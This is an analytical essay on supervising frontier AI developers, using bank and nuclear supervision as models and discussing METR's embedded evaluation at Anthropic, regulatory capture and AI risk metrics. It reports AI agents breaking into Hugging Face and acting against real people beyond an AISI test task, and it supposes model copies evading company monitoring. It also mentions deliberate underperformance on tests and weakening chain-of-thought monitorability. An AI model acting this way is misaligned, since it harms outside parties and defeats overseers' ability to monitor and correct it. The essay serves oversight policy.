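Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, proposes that governments supervise frontier AI developers, a stronger arrangement than companies inviting evaluators in. He argues that governments should supervise an industry only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. He thinks frontier AI developers meet all three conditions.

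Under Wills's scheme, a developer could not do certain things, such as train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless it submitted to supervision. It would then file regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could ask for more about anything that worried them. At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, order changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

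A company that holds something back risks a fine under the state reporting laws, perhaps years later, but under the ban in Wills's scheme it could lose permission to train its next model.

Wills draws on banking because supervision began there, though he also mentions aviation, nuclear power and medicines as fields where companies know more than the government does. Banking is probably the closest match to AI. A large bank is hard to understand from outside, its risks change quickly, and it can arrange its affairs to look good on any fixed reporting form. An aviation regulator can concentrate on approving a new design and check production more lightly afterwards. But an AI developer may be most dangerous between releases, while it uses an unreleased model for its own research, and a supervisor who checked only at release would miss that.

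Permanent teams are expensive, so they make sense only when there are few firms to watch and a failure would do great damage. Only a handful of American companies train frontier models. A supervisor that assigned 20 people to each of five companies, roughly as many as the New York Fed had for each of its largest banks, would need about 100 people. That is fewer than worked on the 2009 stress test. Recruiting them would be the main difficulty, because AI companies can pay much more. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making authority would attract some.

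### Does a supervisor need a desk in the building?

The best-known on-site supervisors work in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US federal agency for civilian nuclear safety, posts resident inspectors to the country's 54 nuclear power plants. The inspectors have offices at the plants, and the commission's rules require owners to give them immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's. AI companies now describe their evaluators' access in almost the same words.

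Being on site at a nuclear plant is valuable because an inspector walking around can notice a leaking pipe, a propped-open door or an exhausted crew. Bank examiners mostly study documents and talk to people, which is why the New York Fed's teams could move much of their work off site, and why British bank supervisors mostly aren't based inside the banks.

AI companies are more like banks here. Almost everything a supervisor would want to see is digital, including test results, logs of what models did, and staff messages about whether a result was worrying. A supervisor with good remote access might learn as much as one working on site. The main exception is testing that requires a model's weights, which is more secure on the company's premises than on another copy elsewhere.

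Embedding evaluators in a company matters less than letting them open any file and question anyone without an appointment, because a company could give them an office and still show them very little.

### The evaluators whom companies have invited

The idea moved from policy papers to company practice in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and their training process. He cited as a precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

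Amodei argued for acting now because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress sharply since the summer. He also took the July break-in at Hugging Face as a warning about every company, including his own. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

He wanted companies to coordinate on slowing down, and he called embedded evaluators the key step because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to verify it. Bank examiners have a broader job because they look for anything that might make the bank fail, whether or not the bank has promised anything about it.

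Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. On 15 October it said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), says that the METR team's six members use company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

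Accenture's part involves more money. Its AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying for them.

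Other companies have let outsiders in for shorter periods. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he too supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out a three-week exercise inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal AI agents on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to a summary of related reports in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

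A bank examiner who had found those vulnerabilities would have added them to the bank's list of required repairs and gone back to test whether the bank had fixed them. Examiners caught Signature's managers this way, reporting problems as fixed when they weren't. Outside evaluators can do this only if the company lets them return.

Earlier in 2026, METR had tried something closer to a horizontal review. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), and to non-public information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that included non-public details only if the companies had approved them. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or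 not anyone was releasing a model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of what deep access can achieve is METR's study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If it is, a model could become dangerous sooner than officials expect, and this might go unnoticed outside the company until the next release. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and employees' use of AI.

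For its main estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared growth before and after October 2025:

*acceleration* = *recent yearly gain in the score* ÷ *earlier yearly gain in the score*

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year now brings about as much progress on benchmarks as the previous two years did. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

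METR then had to judge the cause. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate has doubled, Anthropic without that help would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate:

2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

METR called the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain, and the late-2025 jump probably had some other causes. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested AI might soon be able to do so.

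The most useful result for certifying an emergency came from comparing the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the company's overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

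Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have given an official the wrong impression. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Like the regulators who doubted Signature's liquidity figures, METR could discount the company's statement because it had another source.

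METR and Anthropic also differed on a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Officials would need both the risk assessment and the judgment about the threshold before an emergency.

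METR's work took 78 days, plus another week until publication, somewhat longer than the 2009 stress test of 19 banks. The comparison is a little unfair because METR had far fewer people and was studying an unfamiliar question for the first time. It will presumably be quicker when it returns. But a government that sent in such a team only once an emergency had begun would wait weeks for the answer.

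### What Anthropic controlled

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The report says the company wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on missing evidence. It listed what it had seen but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

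Anthropic can't stop METR from announcing a conclusion, but these terms let the company make that conclusion impossible to check. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature because companies rarely make standard claims that anyone could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She thinks safety standards can't develop if everyone must rely on opaque judgement. Accountants, by contrast, apply published rules even when they report only that the books are in order.

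The public sees far less of a bank examination report than of METR's report, but the banking agency sees all of it. With METR's report, the government is guaranteed only what the public gets. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was to stop rivals from learning its methods. That is a good reason to keep the redacted material off a website, but a weak reason to withhold it from a government office that could keep it secret.

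Anthropic also influenced what METR studied. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, whereas a bank can't cancel part of its own examination. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so there is no evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

The table compares the arrangement with the two kinds of government supervisor.

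| | Bank examiners | Nuclear resident inspectors | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Federal law opens all of a bank's affairs to them | Federal rules give them access like an employee's | None, since access comes from an agreement |
| Who pays | Mostly banks, through compulsory fees and insurance premiums, plus the Federal Reserve's own income | Mostly plant owners, through compulsory fees | Donors for METR, plus free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic and Accenture both invest in Accenture's work |
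| Who can end access | The government | The government | Anthropic |
| Who receives findings | The agency and the bank, in confidence | The agency, the owner and mostly the public | Anthropic, and the public after redactions |
| Duty to alert government | Part of the job | Part of the job, and owners must report a declared emergency within an hour | None in law |

The difference in funding between bank examiners and evaluators inside AI companies is smaller than it looks, because banks and power companies also pay for their own supervision. But their fees are compulsory, so a bank that dislikes an examiner can't pay less, and it can't withdraw the examiner's access either. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

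The last row matters most in a crisis. Suppose an evaluator learns on a Saturday that copies of an internal model are evading the company's monitoring. A bank examiner in that position would call the office, which might be preparing papers for the Treasury that evening. The evaluator would probably tell the company's safety team first. After that, it isn't clear which official the evaluator should call, how much the evaluator may disclose, or whether anyone in the government would know how to act on the information.

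A law could settle these points, and Amodei now wants one. In November he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI, along with rules on risk assessment, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower progress at the frontier. If a law only required every company to have evaluators, the government would still have to wait for their published report.

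### The case against METR

Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges published the essay in the same month as Amodei's proposal, before Anthropic announced METR's new access and before METR published its findings.

The most serious charge is that METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with people who work at them. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would have to turn down the audit. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts tokens (units of text that a model processes, which companies normally sell), and Gyges values these in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a charitable funder whose main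 donors have invested in Anthropic, but concedes that nobody can prove the funder meant the money for METR when it gave it to RAND.

Gyges's other objections concern size and power. Anthropic has thousands of employees, while METR has told reporters that it has about 35, only some of whom evaluate models. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has. Bank regulators work for the government, and a banker who deceives them can go to prison.

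The objection that METR has too few staff is weaker than it sounds. A New York Fed team of about 20 might supervise a bank with more than 200,000 employees, or one supervisor for every 10,000. If Anthropic had 6,000 employees, a METR team of six would be one for every 1,000. But the Fed's teams also had regular reports in familiar formats and specialists to call on. METR is most short of this kind of support, which takes longer to build than a bigger team. METR can probably afford to hire, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

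Gyges also calls Amodei's comparison with bank regulators a malicious lie. METR's social ties and lack of authority are real, but they don't show what Amodei intended. His essay mentions banking only as a precedent for outsiders working alongside employees.

Anthropic has published its own case for the arrangement. It says it can't release everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the material to outsiders who can report their conclusions. It also says that evaluators make the company's accountability easier to verify without reducing it. To keep evaluators independent, Anthropic says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

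METR meets those conditions fairly well. Accenture's position is harder to judge. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a business group with Accenture to help companies adopt Claude, along with Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is large enough to survive without this business, but it would be evaluating the safety of a product it earns money by promoting.

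METR addresses doubts about its independence partly through disclosure. In the November report, it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the risk report and the warning threshold, shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would have left those points out.

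A finding of faster progress is not especially embarrassing for a company that sells AI, and Amodei had already announced much the same thing in September. A harder test would be a finding that should stop a valuable release, and nobody yet knows how METR or Anthropic would respond to one.

### Capture, and what banks' supervisors do about it

The worry about METR's friendships is an old one in banking. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the industry instead of the public, and it can happen without bribes. Supervisors may hope to work for the firm one day, come to see problems as its managers do, or depend on the firm for so much information that they stop questioning it. Any of these could undermine an emergency finding, because someone has to be willing to disbelieve the company when the relationship is under the most strain.

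Government employment doesn't remove the risk of capture. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) drew on interviews with 69 of the OCC's large-bank staff and a close review of three examinations. It found that the OCC did not require teams to record the internal debates, or the communications with banks, that led to important decisions, and that it required them to delete drafts of key documents. The OCC also had no policy of checking its own data for conflicts of interest when it assigned people to examination teams. It assessed its risk of capture using only the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners rotated between banks.

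These gaps in safeguards don't show that any examiner had been lenient with a bank. But the OCC agreed with only one of GAO's nine recommendations, disagreed with five and took no position on three.

GAO groups the remedies for regulatory capture by purpose. Some reduce what a firm gains by capturing any one supervisor, for instance by having several people review a decision or by recording disagreements. Others limit what a firm can offer supervisors, such as a job, or try to build a culture that values independence. Some of these remedies would transfer to AI much better than others.

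Cross-firm review is the part of bank supervision that would transfer best to AI companies. A bank has more trouble winning over a team that examines the same risk at several banks, and the team soon notices if one bank's explanation is unusually convenient. METR's exercise in early 2026 already had this form. Cross-firm reviews would also help officials judge whether a danger at one AI company extends to the others.

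Keeping good records takes little effort, and METR's are in some ways better than the OCC's were in 2019. METR reported its team member's job talks and acknowledged disagreements within the team about how much Anthropic had sped up. A government could require evaluators to keep dissenting views along with the evidence, so that officials could see what the evaluators had argued about if the company later disputed a finding.

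Rotating evaluators would be harder than rotating bank examiners. The Federal Reserve can move an examiner to another bank after five years with little risk to the first bank's business. An evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI may know how Anthropic trains its models, and a rival could copy those methods far more easily than a bank could win over a competitor's borrowers. Evaluators would need strict limits on what information they could take with them. But rotation may also be needed sooner than in banking, because evaluators who belong to the same small professional world as a company's staff may have befriended them long before starting work there.

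Cooling-off periods bar supervisors from working for a firm they have supervised for a set time afterward. US law imposes a one-year period on certain senior bank examiners. The METR team member's job offer shows why evaluators might need one too. But very few people can evaluate a frontier model, and most of their possible employers are AI companies, so a long ban could persuade many of them never to become evaluators. GAO makes the general point that such restrictions shrink the pool of talent. A short, paid ban that covers only the company they evaluated might deter fewer people.

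Using several evaluators also offers some protection. METR and Accenture have different ties to Anthropic, so the same pressure is unlikely to work equally well on both. But this helps only if they sometimes check the same thing. If METR studies research speed while Accenture tests safeguards, each is still the only outside source on its subject.

A government supervisor would have most of these problems too, and some might be worse. Its staff would earn much less than the people they supervised, and elected officials could press it to be lenient. Wills accepts that capture is a real risk, but also warns that supervisors might use their powers too vigorously and hold back useful inventions. The San Francisco examiners who wrote to Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 moved slowly even though they had legal authority, secure funding and no dependence on the bank's goodwill.

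### More people with keys

Every outsider with access gives attackers another way in. Wills lists this as a drawback of supervision, and attackers targeted METR in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models and spent a large amount of its credit. In May, others systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

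A rough calculation shows how the risk adds up. If *n* organisations hold the same secret and each has a probability *s* of losing it in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

With *s* at 3 percent, the chance of a leak is 3 percent for one organisation and about 9 percent for three together. The formula assumes that the organisations fail independently. It also gives a small nonprofit the same chance of a leak as a company with a large security department, so the real increase could be greater.

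Evaluators can avoid much of this risk by leaving secrets on the company's systems. METR's team at Anthropic works on the company's hardware, so it doesn't need to keep its own copy of everything it reads. Bank regulators plan to do the same with some of their most sensitive material.

Under Anthropic's arrangement, the company could switch off the evaluators' laptops, and it is also the company that would have to answer officials' questions in an emergency. A legal right of access would help. So would a short summary, held by the government and updated regularly, with enough detail to begin work but little that a thief could use.

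## Can an AI developer's condition be measured as a bank's can?

Officials could measure only part of an AI developer's condition. They could count its chips and list its models about as reliably as a bank counts its bonds, and testers can find out whether a model is able to break into a computer network. But nobody has a good measure of how likely a model is to do that without being told to, or of whether its developer would notice.

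Bank supervisors can fall back on one figure, capital, which shows roughly how much can go wrong before the bank fails. The law sets a minimum for it. AI developers have no equivalent, and the other bank measures have only partial counterparts:

| Bank measure | Nearest AI measure | Main weakness of the AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet | Computing power and a list of models | Nobody knows how to turn it into an amount of danger |
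| Liquidity report | Logs of internal deployment | Logs flag only the misbehaviour that monitoring catches |
| Stress test | Tests of dangerous capabilities | They show what a model can do when told to, not what it will do |
| Plan for raising cash in a run | Tests of safeguards | Attackers keep inventing new methods |

### Chips and models as a balance sheet

An AI developer's equivalent of a bank's balance sheet would show how many chips it owns or rents, which models it has trained, and who can run them. Officials could check much of this, because chips leave purchase records and use a lot of electricity. The list of models would include unreleased ones, like the model behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

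In an emergency, officials might want to know how many AI agents a company's chips could run at once:

*agents at once* = *text the chips can process per second* ÷ *text each agent needs per second*

Counting chips gives a poor estimate of how many agents a company can run. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks both, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Suppose a company could run 100,000 agents a year ago and has since grown at the same rates as the world. An official who scaled that number by raw computing capacity would estimate 260,000 agents, but the company could run 460,000.

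A bank's balance sheet also has a common unit. An accountant can add up loans and bonds in dollars and subtract what the bank owes to get its capital. A developer's safeguards and computing power have no common unit, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

### Internal logs as a liquidity report

The largest banks tell the Federal Reserve every working day what cash they have and what they expect to pay. A developer could compile a similar daily report from its logs, showing how many agents ran, which systems they could reach, and how often its monitoring flagged something. The data are already digital, so they could reach officials faster than most bank reports.

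The trouble is that the number of flags depends on two things:

*flagged actions* = *harmful actions* × *share that monitoring catches*

In an invented example, a company's AI agents take 100 harmful actions in one month and monitoring catches half, so the log shows 50 flags. The next month, running on a new model, the agents take 150 and monitoring catches a fifth, so the log shows 30. An official who saw only the log would think the company had become safer.

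This could easily happen, because the share that monitoring catches may be falling. Developers commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked how well such monitoring can work, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties it relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A clean written record is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

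Banks have an outside check that AI developers mostly lack. When money leaves a bank, it also leaves the bank's account at the Federal Reserve, which is how officials discovered Signature's overdraft. If an AI agent does something harmful inside a company, there may be no record of it outside the company.

### The closest thing to a stress test

In November 2026, AISI tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest of its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where models practise attacks. Zero Energy imitates an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for office work, administration and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range's security.

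In this range, unlike earlier ones, AISI planted no weak route for the models to find. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the network. Its only goal was to take administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave it no advice on how to do this.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
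| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model would always succeed, but they make a low success rate very unlikely. The lowest rate that would still produce twelve straight successes at least 5 percent of the time is:

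0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. The network had automatic defences, but no security team watched it or responded. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked security fixes from September onwards.

AISI also misconfigured the network, so the models started with more access to internal systems than it had intended, as an attacker with a foothold would. The next version of the range will test attackers outside the network separately from those already inside, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

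The effect of other conditions is harder to judge. The simulated network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through. The models also had no internet access.

Even so, the change since April was large. That month, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, with a planted route. AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of progress. But the later models did much better on a network with stronger security, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes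 this as a rapid advance.

A second outside evaluator found a sharp rise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. These scores are more useful for tracking progress than a perfect score would be, because they leave room to measure the next model's improvement.

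### What a government could infer

An official with these results could assume that GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards and with a foothold in a similar, unwatched network, would probably take control of it within a day or so for a few hundred dollars. If someone stole the model's weights, the official wouldn't need to spend the first days of the emergency finding out whether the model was dangerous.

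The results also support OpenAI's own rating. Under the company's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. AISI's test bears on the second condition. OpenAI wrote the standard and rated its own model, so the government's separate evidence is valuable, much as an examiner's rating adds to a bank's opinion of itself.

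Testing without safeguards reflects a real situation, because OpenAI's agents were running without them when they broke into Hugging Face. Officials can't learn from the test whether a member of the public could do the same with the released version, or whether an attack would get past an alert security team. The test also gives no evidence about other developers' models, although AISI plans to test some of them. Bank stress tests are more useful for judging the whole system because the Federal Reserve puts many banks through the same scenario.

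The comparison with banking is also flawed because a bank stress test strains the bank itself, so a bad result means the bank is weak. Zero Energy instead put a simulated victim under strain, and the alarming result is the model's success. To learn how strong a developer is, officials would have to test the developer's own controls, as METR and Redwood Research did when they looked for holes in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

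AISI needed five months to build the range, but it tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. The twelve runs probably cost around $2,000 in model use. An evaluator who builds the test in advance can therefore answer a question about a new model in about four days, as long as the developer hands the model over. The 2009 stress test of banks likewise made later ones easier.

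Unlike calculating a bank's losses, testing an AI's capabilities can also be dangerous. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. If an emergency had started in September, British officials would have lacked some of their most relevant tests.

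### Safeguards

Supervisors ask a bank how it would raise cash in a run, and whether it has tried. Safeguard tests similarly check what would stop someone from misusing a model. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a big improvement, but a determined attacker will try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work is:

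1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and can restrict suspicious ones, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher, because attackers will look for methods that aren't in OpenAI's set. Banks have a similar problem when they use past withdrawals to predict a run, but depositors don't look for scenarios that the bank's stress test left out.

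### How tests can mislead

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled human partner could help a model do more than it did in the test. A pass is therefore much stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

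A model might also hide what it can do. In 2025 AISI found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose if testers told them to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI had not yet found evidence of models doing so spontaneously. Since then models have become better at telling when they are in a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs of this than before. This weakens tests of how a model behaves, because good behaviour in a test it recognises may not continue outside. The Zero Energy result is unaffected, since a model can't fake a successful attack.

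Tests also become less useful once models solve nearly everything in them, because the results then hardly distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) gave an example from METR's tests, which measure the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A bank supervisor would learn very little from an estimate that a bank's capital ratio was between 5 and 66 percent. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported for METR that the abilities that could speed up AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

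Many tests have more ordinary faults. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verified one and judged three flawed. The other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### How fast a score goes out of date

In March 2023, Treasury staff worked from balance sheets that were ten weeks old. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, can show what the same delay would mean for AI. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On that trend, a report that was ten weeks old would miss:

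14 × 10 ÷ 52 ≈ 2.7 points

But scores rise in jumps, when a new model comes out. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and the record went from 169 to 174 that day, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported. At the trend rate, 5 points would take about 19 weeks:

5 ÷ 14 × 52 ≈ 19

A report written on 8 November would have been wrong by 5 points a day later, while another could have stayed accurate for ten weeks if no better model had appeared. Silicon Valley Bank's deposits also changed little for ten weeks before the two-day run. So a government that wanted to keep up would gain more from immediate notice of each new model than from more frequent reports. It would also need that notice before release, because Anthropic had Fable 5.2 before the public did.

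A gap of a point or two on the index may not mean much, so an official shouldn't read much into it. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra only a 72 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

More importantly, the index measures general ability rather than danger. No score on it marks the point at which a model becomes unsafe, whereas a bank's capital has a legal minimum and a clear zero. Two models with equal scores might differ greatly in hacking skill, and the score doesn't reflect safeguards, the number of copies running or the systems they can reach. It isn't even a simple guide to how useful a model is at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

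A measure of one danger would serve officials better, but it may go out of date even faster. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, again in human working time, that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then did better than it had projected, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. For a report that is ten weeks (2.3 months) old, the correction is:

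*current length* = *reported length* × 2^(*age in months* ÷ *doubling time in months*)

The current figure would be about 22 percent above the reported one if the doubling time were 8 months, and about 40 percent above if it were 4.7 months. To correct an old report, officials would therefore need to know the rate of progress, and AISI's estimate of that rate changed by almost half in three months.

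### Developers a government can't supervise

All these measures are easier to collect from a company that has to provide them. A US supervisor could demand logs from OpenAI but not from a developer in China or from the users of open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the weights. Those users can remove the safeguards, and once copies of a model have spread, nobody can switch them all off.

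Such models are only months behind the leading closed ones. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch's estimate in October 2026 was 6 to 7 months.

Epoch also found that GLM 5.3, in a sealed test environment, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It used published security fixes that had not yet reached users. The same approach failed against Chrome, though Epoch thinks a stronger model might succeed.

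Computing power is only a rough guide to what foreign companies could build. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, by Epoch's count. Smuggled chips are harder to count. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth reached China through Malaysia.

Officials have dealt with firms outside their reach when those firms contacted them for help, as the British pension funds' managers did in 2022, but someone using an open model to attack a power company won't contact them.

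Supervising the leading companies could still help here by showing governments what open models will soon be able to do. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, so if the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open model should match its hacking ability between about March and June 2027. Governments can also download an open model and test it without asking permission, which they can't do with a secret model inside a company. Testing would tell them what the model can do, but not who is using it or for what.

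### Banks' figures mislead too

AI measures should not be held to a standard that banking has never met. Bankers and supervisors agreed on what to measure, yet Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity ratings and Signature's capital looked healthy before the banks failed.

Agreement does provide a way to learn from mistakes. Cole and Gunther could measure how quickly ratings went out of date because they had hundreds of bank failures to compare them with. AI has no comparable record of disasters, so officials can't yet say which warning signs come before one, or how often those signs are false alarms.

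The lack of settled measures may strengthen the case for supervisors with discretion. Suppose a law passed in early 2026 had required every developer to report its models' results on The Last Ones. By November the leading models had beaten a much harder network, so officials would have learned very little from the required figure. Changing the law might have taken a year. A supervisor could have asked for a new test the same week, or asked the company's staff what worried them about the latest model. Fixed reports work better for information that stays meaningful, such as the number of chips a company has and the models it is running.

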